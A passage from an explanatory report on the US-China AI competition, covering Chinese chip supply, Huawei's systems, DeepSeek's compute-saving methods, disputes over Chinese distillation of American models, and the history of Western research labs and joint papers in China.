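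China is only beginning to produce its own high-bandwidth memory. Epoch AI estimates that just 240,000 of Huawei's 1.5 million chips in 2026 contain Chinese high-bandwidth memory. Another 750,000 use a slower kind of memory that is easier to make. The rest use memory from the old stockpile and from illegal imports.

Huawei has adapted its designs to the shortage of fast memory. A language model first processes the user's request, which takes a lot of arithmetic, and then generates its answer one piece at a time, fetching its parameters from memory at each step. Huawei sells one version of the Ascend 950 with slower memory for processing requests, and reserves the fast memory for another version meant for generating answers.

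#### Systems and software

Huawei also tries to make up for weak chips by connecting more of them. Its CloudMatrix system joins 384 Ascend chips, compared with 72 in Nvidia's standard rack, and Huawei planned to ship a system of 8,192 by the end of 2026. Nvidia's 72 chips can all exchange data at full speed at once. In Huawei's largest system, messages between distant chips share connections and can delay each other, so programmers must keep most communication between nearby chips. Huawei has not published measurements showing how well this works.

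Software is the other weakness of Chinese chips. Developers know Nvidia's programming tools well, and Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* describes the Chinese alternatives as unstable, poorly documented and full of bugs. DeepSeek tried to train its planned R2 model on Huawei's Ascend chips but could not complete a run, even with Huawei's engineers on hand, and went back to Nvidia.

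More recent reports are better for China. Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims* reports that Meituan, a Chinese delivery company, claims to have trained a trillion-parameter model on 50,000 Chinese chips. Hugging Face's *On the Shifting Global Compute Landscape* finds that Chinese chips already run popular models and are beginning to train them. These cases show that large-scale training on Chinese chips is becoming practical, but not that it is as cheap or as fast as training on Nvidia's.

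### Electricity

China has the advantage in electricity. It generates more than twice as much as the United States, where developers often wait years to connect a large data centre to the grid. Luong reports that three poorer regions, Gansu, Guizhou and Inner Mongolia, have offered to cut cloud companies' electricity bills by up to half. Data centres that use Chinese chips often receive such subsidies.

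Cheap power partly offsets inefficient chips. Horinger's computing equipment has 170 megawatts of power for 81,000 H100-equivalents, or about 2.1 kilowatts each. Nvidia's H100 servers need about 1.3 kilowatts per chip, and its newer chips do more work with the same energy. A Chinese operator can afford the extra electricity, but electricity cannot make up for a shortage of chips. Power would become a real advantage if China could make or import enough chips to use it.

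### How Chinese laboratories do more with less

DeepSeek's V3, released in December 2024, is the best-documented example of a strong model built with limited compute. Its technical report describes three main ways of saving compute.

The first is a mixture-of-experts design. Parts of the model consist of many separate blocks, called experts, and for each token the model uses only the few that seem most relevant. V3 has 671 billion parameters but uses 37 billion for any one token. The approximate compute for training a language model is:

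C ≈ 6 × (parameters used per token) × (number of training tokens)

The 6 comes from about two operations per parameter when the model makes a prediction and four more when training corrects it. V3 trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, so its pretraining took about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations. A model that used all 671 billion parameters for every token would have needed 18 times as many. It would probably also have been better, so the true saving is smaller.

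DeepSeek made the large-scale version of this design popular among open-weight developers, though it did not invent the design. Moonshot's Kimi K2 has about a trillion parameters and uses 32 billion of them per token. One of Alibaba's Qwen3 models has 235 billion and uses 22 billion.

DeepSeek also reduced the memory V3 needs for attention, the mechanism by which a model refers back to earlier text. For every token it has read, a model normally stores two sets of numbers in each layer. With V3's dimensions that would be 2 × 128 × 128 = 32,768 numbers. V3 instead stores a 576-number summary and reconstructs what it needs from that, which cuts this memory use by a factor of 57. The saving matters most when many people use the model at once or give it long documents. V4, released in April 2026, saves more memory by merging the summaries of neighbouring tokens.

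Training with lower-precision numbers speeds up arithmetic. Developers usually store each number in 16 bits, but DeepSeek did most of V3's heaviest calculations in 8 bits. This doubles a chip's peak speed and halves the memory those numbers need, but it also rounds them more coarsely, so DeepSeek kept the more sensitive steps at higher precision. In trial runs, prediction error stayed within 0.25 percent of the error with 16-bit numbers. For V4, DeepSeek reduced some parameters to 4 bits.

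#### What the $5.6 million covers

DeepSeek reported that V3's training took 2.788 million chip-hours on 2,048 H800s, or a little under two months. At an assumed rent of $2 an hour per chip, this comes to $5.576 million. Many commentators took that figure for the cost of creating the model.

DeepSeek's reported training cost covers only the final training run. DeepSeek wrote that the figure excludes earlier research and experiments on the model's design and data. It also excludes salaries and the cost of serving users. The figure is based on a hypothetical rent for the chips. Buying them at $30,000 each would have cost about $61 million.

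The $5.6 million figure is still informative when compared with the cost of other final runs. V3 used less than 1 percent of the compute of Grok 4, a stronger model that came out about seven months later. Comparing the figure with an American laboratory's total budget is misleading, because that budget includes experiments, which DeepSeek left out of its figure.

Efficiency alone cannot close the gap, because DeepSeek publishes its methods and rivals can copy them. Luong notes that mixture-of-experts designs are now standard in leading models everywhere. A company with ten times the compute can use the same methods to train a model ten times larger. Chinese laboratories gain a lasting advantage only from methods that rivals do not copy or that help most when chips are scarce.

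### Do the controls preserve the lag or speed up self-reliance?

Supporters of the controls point to how much computing power chip sales could give China. CFR's *China's AI Chip Deficit* says that exporting three million H200s in 2026 would have given China more computing power than it could make itself until 2028 or 2029, and argues that such sales would help Chinese laboratories close the gap with leading American models. Epoch AI's figures make the claim about computing power plausible, since three million H200s are more than three times Huawei's estimated output for 2026.

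Critics reply that the controls gave Chinese companies a reason to build what they used to buy. In 2025, a Huawei executive said that Chinese chip firms had largely overcome the restrictions, Geopolitechs reported. The executive overstated the case and had an interest in doing so, but Huawei's output did nearly double, from 800,000 chips in 2025 to an estimated 1.5 million in 2026.

Jin and colleagues measured how often people copied language-model projects on GitHub, a code-sharing site, to work on them. Around major American policy changes, weekly copies rose by 0.143 per project among those associated with China and by 0.012 among those associated with the United States. They also found that Chinese research shifted towards methods that save compute after the 2022 controls.

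This is evidence of a change in effort, but weak evidence of its cause. China was promoting open-source AI before 2022, and interest in language models soared everywhere when ChatGPT appeared, a few weeks after the first controls. Copying a project is also much easier than building a frontier model. The study gives little indication of whether Chinese developers are closer to the frontier than they would have been with unlimited Nvidia chips.

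The history of the lag does not settle how far the controls hold Chinese developers back either. The lag fell sharply in 2024, soon after Washington had tightened the controls, but Chinese developers were still using chips they had bought legally, as DeepSeek did for V3. The controls had also left gaps, including the H20 and rented capacity. A shortage takes a year or more to affect released models, because companies use up their stocks first and then need months for experiments and training.

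Several kinds of evidence would separate the two readings better:

- **What companies buy when they have a choice.** If Chinese chips were already good enough, developers would prefer them even with Nvidia's on offer. So far they have wanted the H200, and Beijing has had to hold it back. This suggests that Chinese import policy now protects Huawei's market at least as much as American export policy does.
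- **Which chips train the best models.** A Chinese model within a few months of the frontier, trained from start to finish on Chinese chips, would be strong evidence of self-reliance. Independent observers would need to confirm the hardware, since a developer may have political reasons to claim that it used Chinese chips.
- **Compute per unit of capability.** If scarcity makes Chinese laboratories more inventive, they should need less compute than American ones for an equally good model released at the same time. Outsiders can rarely check this, because most American developers don't publish their training compute.
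- **How the lag responds to changes in supply.** The stockpile of foreign memory was due to run out in 2026, and the rule on rented capacity took effect in November. If chips are what holds China back, the lag should grow in 2027 unless Beijing releases the H200s in Hong Kong. If it stays the same or shrinks without them, the controls matter less than their supporters believe.

The evidence so far suggests that the controls severely restrict Chinese compute and have also strengthened the incentive to replace American chips. The replacements are still too few to make up for what the controls keep out. It is less clear how many months of the lag the controls explain, because the compute a laboratory needs depends on how much it can learn from models others have already built.

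## How much do Chinese developers learn from Western models?

A laboratory short of chips can reduce the computing power it needs through distillation, which means training its model on the outputs of a stronger one. American companies accuse Chinese laboratories of doing this on a huge scale, and the Chinese government denies it. If Chinese developers do depend on American models, losing access could leave them further behind.

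### How distillation works

Google researchers published the original method in 2015, for image and speech recognition, according to Toner (2026), in *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on the Judiciary*. Applied to language, it uses the probabilities that a model assigns to every possible next token. The weaker model, called the student, learns to match the probabilities of the stronger one, called the teacher. Companies that sell access to closed models don't reveal enough of these numbers, so developers now usually train on the teacher's text alone. They adjust the student to make this sum as small as possible:

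L = −Σₜ ln q(yₜ | x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁)

- x is the question.
- yₜ is token number t of the teacher's answer.
- q is the probability that the student gives that token, having read the question and the answer so far.

A token that the student gave a probability of 0.9 adds about 0.1 to the sum, while one it gave 0.1 adds about 2.3. Training therefore changes the student most where it would have written something different.

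The teacher's intermediate reasoning is more useful than its final answers because the student can learn each step. American developers therefore hide most of the reasoning their models produce. CNAS's *Adversarial Distillation* (2026) also counts two less direct uses of the teacher as distillation: cleaning up training data and grading the student's own attempts.

### What the experiments show

In the best-known example, DeepSeek trained several smaller models on answers from R1. The scores below, in percent, come from Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026). AIME and MATH contain competition mathematics problems, and GPQA contains graduate-level science questions.

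| Model | Parameters used per token (billions) | AIME | MATH | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 (teacher) | 37 | 79.8 | 97.3 | 71.5 |
| Qwen student | 32 | 72.6 | 94.3 | 62.1 |
| Qwen student | 14 | 69.7 | 93.9 | 59.1 |
| Qwen student | 7 | 55.5 | 92.8 | 49.1 |
| Qwen student | 1.5 | 28.9 | 83.9 | 33.8 |

Even the smallest student model achieved most of R1's score on MATH, but less than half of it on the two harder tests. No student matched R1 on any of the three tests.

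Epoch AI estimated how much pretraining compute distillation saved for the student models. Without distillation, a developer would have needed several times as much compute to match their scores on GPQA, and orders of magnitude more to match their scores on MATH. Epoch AI tentatively estimates a several-fold saving across a broad range of abilities, probably less than tenfold. This broader estimate rests on thin evidence, such as OpenAI's "mini" models, which score close to the full-size ones on many tests but are often worse at recalling facts.

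Other experiments suggest that the benefit depends on how much the student model has left to learn. *The Distillation Game* (2026) trained a small Llama model on worked answers from GPT, Claude and Gemini models. Its score on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, rose from under 1 percent to between 52 and 55 percent. Training on questions and answers without the working raised it only to 3 percent. On the harder MATH test, the working added little, with the student scoring 11 percent without it and 12 to 16 percent with it.

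*DistillGuard* (2026) found almost no benefit for a more capable student model. The researchers trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on answers from a newer Qwen model twice its size, and its mathematics score slipped from 68.4 to 67.8 percent. When they removed the reasoning from the teacher's answers, the score fell to 31.4 percent, so badly chosen data can destroy ability the student already had. *Beyond Imitation* (2026) also reports that larger students benefit less. A student with 0.6 billion parameters gained 4.3 points on olympiad mathematics, while one with 8 billion lost a point.

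These student models are far smaller than Kimi K3 or DeepSeek V4, so the results don't directly apply to them. A strong student could still improve a lot by learning from a teacher model that is well ahead of it in some subject. Nathan Lambert, who has helped build the open Olmo models, makes this point in Interconnects AI's *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* He expects large gains where a laboratory lacks its own training process for a skill and small gains elsewhere.

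Copying also works less well for long tasks, where a model has to recover from its own mistakes. *Communicative On-Policy Distillation* (2026) compared several ways of training a student model on such tasks. A student that learned only from its own successes, without a teacher, scored 52.1. One that imitated a teacher's responses scored 55.4. The best version, which made its own attempts and used the teacher's advice to judge them, scored 59.8.

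### Why a follower that only distils stays behind

A follower cannot start copying a model until the model is released. It must then collect the model's answers, train on them and test the result, while the leader is already working on the next model. If collecting takes one month and training three, the follower is at least four months behind, plus however long the leader waited to release the model.

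Distillation also covers only part of the training. Developers mostly use the teacher's answers early in post-training, to give the student a basic grasp of a skill. In the next stage, reinforcement learning, the student attempts many problems and the developer rewards the successful attempts. Most of the computing at that stage goes into generating the student's own attempts, which another model's answers can't replace.

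A distilled model can still surpass the model it was trained on. Lambert cites Claude Sonnet, which was once ahead of the larger Claude Opus, largely, he thinks, because Anthropic had distilled it well from Opus. A Chinese lab could also distill from several models and add its own improvements. Followers are therefore bound to stay behind only if they do nothing but copy, and none of the leading Chinese labs only copies.

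### What American companies and agencies allege

Soon after DeepSeek's R1 appeared in early 2025, OpenAI accused DeepSeek of taking the hidden reasoning of OpenAI's models. In February 2026 OpenAI wrote to a committee of the US House of Representatives about Chinese distillation. That month Anthropic named DeepSeek, Moonshot and the Shanghai start-up MiniMax in *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026). Anthropic counted more than 16 million exchanges with Claude, mostly about programming, reasoning and the use of software tools.

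The company published much larger numbers that September, in Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026).

| Laboratory | Period in 2026, or date of report | Exchanges with Claude |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Reported in February | 150,000 |
| Moonshot | Reported in February | 3.4 million |
| MiniMax | Reported in February | 13 million |
| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | 400,000 |
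| Alibaba | May to July | 151 million |
| Moonshot | May to July | 23 million |
| Z.ai | 17 days in June and July | 3.4 million |
| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | 12.1 million |

Counting exchanges is a crude way to measure learning. Lambert assumed 10,000 to 25,000 tokens per exchange, which gives 150 to 400 billion tokens for the February total. That would be enough to improve a model's post-training meaningfully, since a comparable dataset for Olmo 3 had 20 billion. But he argued that DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges would have had a negligible effect at most.

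On the same assumption, Alibaba's 151 million exchanges would come to 1.5 to 3.8 trillion tokens, a tenth to a quarter of what DeepSeek used to pretrain V3. Anthropic says Alibaba also used Claude to help with its own research and software, so not all of those tokens would have been training material.

Outsiders can't check these counts, and Anthropic has an interest in the argument because it supports export controls. In February it argued that much of China's progress came from American models, so people are wrong to take that progress as proof that the controls have failed.

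On 8 September 2026, three US security agencies named DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai in *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (NSA, CISA and FBI, 2026). They called distillation the "core" of these companies' development strategy, "not merely a supplement", and judged that the Chinese government was probably aware of it.

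The advisory lists GPT-5 among the models that DeepSeek distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3, but OpenAI didn't release GPT-5 until August 2025, seven months after R1 and eight after V3. The agencies may have meant later versions of R1 and V3, but GPT-5 still came out after the period they give for the distillation.

The agencies also wrote that Moonshot used a significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3. Fable 5 came out only about five weeks before Kimi K3, and US export controls kept customers from using it for part of that time. Lambert, in *How distillation is used today*, thinks Fable 5 probably had no effect on Kimi K3 because the timing was too tight. The agencies may have unpublished evidence, but what they published doesn't establish that distillation is the core of any company's strategy.

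#### Traces in the models

Researchers have also looked for signs of distillation in the models themselves. In *Frontier models need only one text*, Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026) asked leading models to name the laboratory behind a piece of AI writing. Two of the models were right for 98 percent of texts from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, but for at most 35 percent of texts from eight other laboratories. They usually mistook Kimi K3 for Claude, and Alibaba's Qwen3.8 models for GPT.

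This suggests that Moonshot and Alibaba trained on text from American models, though some of it could have come from the open web. It is weak evidence of how much ability their models gained from that text, since a model can pick up Claude's style without picking up its skill at programming.

A more direct test relies on the teacher model's reasoning. *Reference-Based Distillation Detection in LLMs* (2026) identified the true teacher from ten candidates for all seven models it examined. The teacher was R1 every time, and DeepSeek publishes R1's reasoning. The method is much less reliable for closed models that show only answers or summaries, and the American accusations are about those models.

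### The replies, and the dispute over how much it matters

After Kimi K3's release, the Chinese government responded directly for the first time to the accusation that Moonshot had distilled American models to build it. In *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question*, the spokesperson said the accusations lacked evidence and amounted to a double standard, because American companies distil Chinese models too. The ministry also pointed to the very short interval between American and Chinese releases.

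That last argument is somewhat convincing. Kimi K3.1 Pro became available 52 days after the first American model at its level on the Artificial Analysis Progress Index, and copying that model from scratch in that time would have been very hard. But Moonshot could have learned from older American models and then added data from the new one late in training. Anthropic says MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to a new Claude model within 24 hours of its release.

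In private, Chinese officials took a different line. AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026), a Reuters report from November, describes talks in Chengdu in July where US Commerce Department officials raised the issue. The Chinese side defended distillation as a standard technique and was open to acting against intellectual property theft, but made no firm commitments.

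Reuters also reviewed more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and other documents, which show that some Chinese researchers use American models openly. A team at Shanghai Jiao Tong University, for example, selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 and turned them into 10,750 training examples in two languages for a Qwen model. The team warned that relying too much on distillation could stifle original work. In the documents, the government encourages distillation as a way to make AI cheaper for industry, but does not tell companies to distil American models.

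A US official told Reuters that Washington considers industrial-scale distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers disagreed, calling it one factor alongside advances in engineering, algorithms, data and model design.

Helen Toner, who now leads a Georgetown University research centre on technology and security, sides more with those two. She told the Senate in April that the evidence of Chinese distillation was strong, but that distillation was unlikely to be the primary factor. CNAS replies, in effect, that well-funded firms in a fiercely competitive market would not put so much effort into something that didn't help. This shows that the firms expect a benefit, but it could be a modest one, because buying answers costs little compared with building a data centre.

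The test scores don't settle the dispute either. Chinese models come closest to American ones on science, mathematics and routine programming, which may be the easiest skills to copy. But CNAS acknowledges that the same pattern would appear if Chinese companies had concentrated on the most useful skills. Measuring the effect properly would require training the same frontier model twice, with and without the American data, which would cost hundreds of millions of dollars.

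### Contract, crime and ordinary practice

Distillation itself is not illegal. Developers routinely distil their own large models into cheaper ones, as Google does for Gemini Flash, and companies generally tolerate academic researchers who distil commercial models.

OpenAI and Anthropic restrict the use of their models' output to build competing models. A developer who ignores the restriction breaks a contract, and the company's usual remedies are to close the account or sue. Interconnects AI notes that no company has taken action against the smaller model builders who have broken such terms.

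Some of the conduct that Anthropic alleges, such as paying with stolen cards, is a crime whatever the purpose. A charge of trade secret theft is less certain. Toner told the Senate that it might apply if distillation allowed a company to recreate a competitor's training data. In Chengdu, the American officials said only that some activities could amount to theft of intellectual property.

Congress may create a clearer basis for penalties. In April 2026, a House committee unanimously approved a bill that would direct the government to identify and punish foreign companies that extract AI models' capabilities without permission.

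### Closing direct access

OpenAI never officially offered its models in China, but it did little to stop developers there from using them until July 2024, when it began blocking their access. In September 2025 Anthropic stopped serving Chinese-owned companies, even those based outside China.

The bans didn't end the use of American models. Anthropic's counts for the spring and summer of 2026 add up to about 190 million exchanges, well over ten times its February total, though part of the increase may reflect better detection. *America Won't Beat the Distillation Ecosystem* (Uren, 2026) describes a grey market that sells access to professors, students, programmers and hobbyists in China as well as to AI companies, so the market would survive even if every laboratory stopped distilling.

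Withholding a model from the public seems to work better. By September Anthropic had seen no attempts to distil Mythos Preview or Mythos 5, which only selected customers can use. But protecting one model may just redirect the effort to others. Anthropic reports that Z.ai gave up trying to learn hacking skills from Fable 5 because of the model's safeguards and turned instead to an older Claude model and another American company's best model.

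### Learning in the other direction

Chinese developers once openly built on American open-weight models. Yi-34B was China's best model at the end of 2023. Its developer 01.AI, a start-up founded by Kai-Fu Lee, based the design on Meta's Llama but trained the parameters itself. Researchers in both countries used Llama for their experiments at the time, and Meta's rivals could build on what they found. Lambert (2026) observes in *Open models in perpetual catch-up* that researchers now usually use Qwen.

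Western companies now learn from Chinese models too. Meta has used Qwen, and Cursor has used Kimi. Sequoia Capital's *America's Open-Model Paradox* reports that Thinking Machines, an American start-up, pretrained its Inkling model independently, then started post-training with data generated by Moonshot's Kimi K2.5. So the Chinese ministry's claim that American companies distil Chinese models is true of at least some of them.

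However, Moonshot's terms allowed Thinking Machines to do this, while OpenAI's and Anthropic's would have forbidden doing the same with GPT or Claude. If Moonshot did train on Claude, some of Claude's abilities may have reached Thinking Machines through China. The Chinese ministry says nearly 200 American start-ups have urged the US government not to cut off their access to Chinese open models.

Methods travel as well as models. DeepSeek published a form of reinforcement learning called group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), in which a model attempts the same problem several times. The developer then compares each attempt with the group:

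Aᵢ = (rᵢ − r̄) / s

- Aᵢ determines how strongly training encourages or discourages attempt i.
- rᵢ is the reward for that attempt, for example 1 if it is correct and 0 if not.
- r̄ is the group's average reward, and s is the standard deviation, a measure of how much the rewards vary.

With GRPO, if one attempt in four is correct, it gets a value of about +1.7 and each of the others about −0.6. Older methods usually needed to train a second large model to estimate how well each attempt was going, but GRPO does not. The French company Mistral used a version of GRPO for Magistral, its first reasoning model. OpenAI and Anthropic publish too little about their training for outsiders to know how much they have borrowed.

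Copying may not shorten China's lag, because Chinese and Western developers learn from each other. Epoch AI points out that developers with plenty of compute can copy those with little, especially when those with little publish their models. Copying a model's answers helps the follower more than the leader, but published methods help both.

### Would the lag grow if distillation stopped?

Epoch AI estimates that the world's AI compute has been growing 3.3-fold a year, which means it doubles in about 7 months and quadruples in about 14. Halving the compute needed to train a model would therefore make up for a compute lag of roughly 7 months, and cutting it to a quarter would make up for roughly 14. Chinese developers trail by about 20 months in compute but only about six months in models. Distillation could explain that whole 14-month difference if it cuts the compute they need to a quarter.

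That is an upper estimate of distillation's share, because DeepSeek's efficiency methods and published research must account for some of those 14 months. Chinese laboratories would also replace some of the lost data. *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be* (2026), by a researcher at the AI company Zyphra, argues that they could pay Chinese experts to write worked solutions, as American laboratories pay Western experts. On this view, they distil because it is cheaper and easier. CNAS counters that China's industry for such data is underdeveloped, which would make the switch slow at first.

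The Zyphra researcher also argues that reinforcement learning now produces the largest gains. DeepSeek showed in early 2025 that a model could learn to reason this way without worked examples from a teacher, though less efficiently. Lambert agrees that distillation matters less than it did, because reinforcement learning accounts for a growing share of a model's final performance.

Anthropic's counts of distillation rose enormously during 2026, but the lag on Epoch AI's index varied between about four and eight months without a clear downward trend. If distillation were the main cause of China's progress, the lag should have shortened. The lack of a trend is only weak evidence against the official American view, since the lag might have grown without the extra data.

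The public cannot use Anthropic's Mythos 5, and Anthropic had seen nobody distil it, but Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro matched it in three simulated cyberattacks within four to five months. Moonshot could have learned general reasoning from other American models, and Anthropic says its own research found that such gains carry over into hacking. But the result shows that withholding one model doesn't stop a Chinese laboratory from catching up with it in at least some tasks.

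Ending distillation would therefore probably widen the lag temporarily, by months at most. Interconnected's *Why do some Chinese AI labs distill* also predicts a temporary setback, with independent laboratories suffering most because large internet companies have valuable data of their own. Moonshot, one of the independents, has made several of China's strongest models. The national lag depends only on China's best model, so a setback at Moonshot could widen it even if most Chinese companies were barely affected, unless Alibaba or ByteDance took Moonshot's place.

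## What have Western laboratories and joint research in China contributed?

Chinese researchers were working for American technology companies long before Chinese companies could train models on the answers of American models. Microsoft opened a research laboratory in Beijing in 1998. Baidu later opened one in California, and academics in the two countries wrote tens of thousands of AI papers together. Many of these ties have weakened since about 2019, yet Chinese models have moved closer to the frontier.

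### Microsoft Research Asia

Microsoft opened the Beijing laboratory to recruit Chinese scientists. Bill Gates saw it as a way to tap China's "deep pool of intellectual talent", according to the New York Times article *Microsoft debates what to do with AI lab in China* (Weise, 2024). The company hired hundreds of researchers, who worked on speech, images and face recognition. The laboratory's first head was Kai-Fu Lee, who later wrote *AI Superpowers*. Microsoft renamed the laboratory Microsoft Research Asia in 2001.

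Its best-known result is the residual network, which Kaiming He, Xiangyu Zhang, Shaoqing Ren and Jian Sun published in 2015. A neural network passes data through a series of layers, and more layers should let it learn more complicated patterns. In practice, very deep networks did worse than shallower ones, even on the data used to train them. The Beijing team solved this with a shortcut around each small block of layers:

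y = x + F(x)

- x is the data that enters the block.
- F(x) is the change that the block learns to make.
- y is the data that leaves the block.

If a block isn't useful, it can learn to set F(x) to zero and pass x on unchanged, so extra layers do less harm. The shortcut also carries the corrections made during training directly back to the early layers. The team trained a network of 152 layers and won that year's ImageNet competition in image recognition. In 2017 Google researchers built the same shortcut into the transformer, the design used in both Chinese and American language models.

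Former staff of the laboratory later held senior posts across Chinese AI. Lee founded the start-up 01.AI. Jiang Daxin left Microsoft to start StepFun in Shanghai, and two former colleagues from the laboratory were to join him, according to the Chinese technology site ijiwei. *Microsoft retreats in China*, a Reuters report published in The Standard, also found alumni among the senior leaders of DeepSeek and of SenseTime, a company known for face recognition.

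These careers don't show how much the laboratory contributed, because it hired some of China's strongest graduates, who might have founded or led companies anyway. A fair test would compare its hires with equally able graduates who never worked there. Former staff founded none of the six companies that lead Chinese AI in 2026, although some have held important posts in them.

#### The debate over keeping it

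The laboratory became a political problem as relations between the United States and China worsened. In 2018 its researchers co-wrote three AI papers with academics at a university run by China's military. Members of Congress warned about such cooperation, and Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, and its president, Brad Smith, debated the laboratory's future for at least a year, according to the news site Benzinga.

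In January 2024 the head of Microsoft Research, Peter Lee, told Weise there had been "no discussion or advocacy" to close the laboratory. Four people had told her the idea of closing or moving it had come up, but that Microsoft's leaders wanted to keep it in China. Two people later told Reuters that Microsoft had considered closing it and decided to relocate some of its best researchers instead.

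Microsoft began relocating top AI experts from China in 2023, starting with a new laboratory in Vancouver, as TechNode's *Microsoft to move top AI experts from China to lab in Canada* (2023) reported. In 2024 it offered 1,000 of its top engineers in China a move to the United States or one of three other Western countries. Only about a third accepted, according to The Standard.

Microsoft Research Asia now has sites in Beijing, Shanghai, Hong Kong, Tokyo, Singapore and Vancouver, according to its *About us* page. The Singapore laboratory completed its first year in September 2026, according to Microsoft Research's *Singapore lab builds connections, drives frontier research in year one* (2026). In China, Microsoft does no quantum computing research, and American export controls limit its engineers' access to advanced chips and models.

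Other sites have closed. IBM announced in August 2024 that it would close its Chinese research and development department. In early 2025, Microsoft shut a separate laboratory in Shanghai that helped companies develop AI products (Chen, *Microsoft shutters AI lab in Shanghai, signalling a broader pullback from China*). Amazon closed its Shanghai AI laboratory in July 2025. Microsoft also cut hundreds of cloud computing jobs in mainland China in June 2026. *Microsoft cuts hundreds of mainland cloud jobs* (Feng, 2026) linked those cuts to limits on moving data between China and the United States. Those were mostly business and engineering jobs, so their loss matters less for research.

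### Baidu in California and Google in Beijing

In May 2014 the Chinese company Baidu hired Andrew Ng as its chief scientist and opened a laboratory for him in Silicon Valley. Ng had helped found Google's deep learning team. His group at Baidu developed Deep Speech, a speech recognition system, and showed that nearly the same design worked for English and Mandarin.

In 2017, the year Ng left, researchers at the laboratory published an early study of how models improve with more data. They found that error fell along a predictable curve:

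E(m) = α × m⁻ᵇ + γ

- E(m) is the model's error after training on m examples.
- α and b are constants measured for each task, with b above zero.
- γ is the error that no amount of data removes.

If b were 0.1, ten times as much data would cut the removable part of the error by about 21 percent. Such curves let a developer estimate from small experiments whether a large training run is worth its cost. OpenAI published its own, much better-known scaling laws for language models in 2020. Dario Amodei, now head of Anthropic, co-wrote that paper and had worked at Baidu's laboratory in 2014 and 2015.

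Baidu paid for this research, but American companies got more out of it. Baidu is not among China's leading model developers in 2026, so owning a laboratory in the United States evidently did not guarantee it a lasting advantage from the laboratory's ideas.

Google's AI laboratory in Beijing was active for a shorter time, too briefly to explain much of China's later progress. Google had withdrawn its search engine from mainland China in 2010, but in December 2017 it announced the laboratory under Fei-Fei Li, then chief scientist for AI at its cloud business. Li returned to Stanford the following year. In 2019 the most senior US military officer told the Senate that Google's work in China indirectly benefited the Chinese military. In July 2020 Google's chief executive told Congress that its AI work in China involved only a handful of people on open-source projects.

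### British universities and Huawei

Britain's ties with China run mainly through universities. Huawei paid for research at several of them, including Cambridge, where it and the telecoms company BT began a five-year, £25 million programme in 2017. In January 2019 Oxford stopped accepting new research grants and donations from Huawei, although existing projects continued.

The government then tightened the rules for all universities. Since May 2021, researchers from most countries have needed security clearance before they can work on sensitive technology in Britain, as some foreign students already did. The National Security and Investment Act, in force since January 2022, lets ministers block the sale or licensing of sensitive technology. They first blocked a deal under the act in July 2022, when the University of Manchester planned to license image-sensing technology to a company in Beijing.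 The technology processes images on the camera chip itself, which is useful for fast-moving robots and drones.

These rules block particular projects but allow most cooperation. China was still Britain's strongest partner in AI research in 2024, according to Digital Science's *New report shows China dominates in AI research* (2025). Little evidence connects Huawei's British partnerships to China's leading language models. The Cambridge programme was about communications, and Huawei matters to the AI race mainly as a chip designer.

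### Are joint papers declining?

Researchers in China and the United States wrote more than 46,000 AI papers together in a decade, more than any other pair of countries. Britain was a distant second among China's partners, according to The National's *How US and China collaborate on AI despite rivalry* (2025). This cooperation is now declining by some measures but not by others.

Two sources cover AI alone. Georgetown University's Emerging Technology Observatory tracks AI articles in general. For *The US and China Are Collaborating More Closely on AI*, WIRED used an OpenAI model to search papers from one leading conference, NeurIPS, for American and Chinese institutions. Two others are broader. Kan and Meghjani's *US-China tension fuels decoupling in tech research, study shows* reports data from ASPI, an Australian think tank, on 74 technologies. *Changes in co-publication patterns* (2022)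 covers all the sciences.

| Source | Research covered | US-China papers |
|---|---|---|
| Emerging Technology Observatory | AI | Up by only 3%, while joint work in other fields fell |
| WIRED | NeurIPS papers | 134 of 4,497 in 2024 (3.0%); 141 of 5,290 in 2025 (2.7%) |
| Kan and Meghjani | 74 technologies | A quarter of China's international collaborations, down from over half ten years earlier |
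| *Changes in co-publication patterns* | All sciences | 2.71% of the world's papers in 2019; 2.36% in 2021 |

The number of joint AI papers has held steady or grown slowly, while their share of a fast-growing field has slipped. Part of the decline comes from growth in the total number of papers. China produced under 5 percent of the world's AI publications in 2000 and nearly 36 percent in 2025, according to *Trajectories and Comparative Analysis of Global Countries Dominating AI Publications, 2000-2025* (2025). If Chinese researchers write 100 papers with Americans each year while their total output doubles from 1,000 to 2,000, the joint share falls from 10 percent to 5, even though no partnership has ended.

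Growth in Chinese output can't explain why the American share in ASPI's figures fell from over half to a quarter, because ASPI compares Americans only with China's other foreign partners. Chinese researchers in those 74 technologies have turned towards other countries. Research Information's *China "reshaping global research networks"* describes the same change across all fields, with links to the United States weakening since 2019 and links to the European Union growing stronger.

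*Horizontal and Longitudinal Comparisons Among AI Subfields* (2026), which covers 106,622 papers from 13 leading AI conferences, gives evidence of a sharper break. At the three machine learning conferences, only 5 percent of co-author pairs in 2020–2024 worked in different countries, a far smaller share than in other branches of AI. The researchers suspect that US-China tension is the cause.

That explanation is doubtful because the share of computer vision papers with international authors rose to 40 percent in the same years, and vision is at least as politically sensitive, given its uses in surveillance. The figures also cover all countries, and the count may be too low because the data don't list an institution for some famous papers.

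A dispute in 2026 may affect joint research more than any earlier one. The foundation that runs NeurIPS published sanctions rules that appeared to exclude many Chinese institutions, then withdrew them after four days and apologised. The Wire China's *The AI Science Separation* (2026) reports that the China Association for Science and Technology still will not count papers at NeurIPS 2026 as achievements when it assesses scientists. The number of joint papers at the conference could fall simply because Chinese researchers submit their work elsewhere.

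### Do joint papers have more impact?

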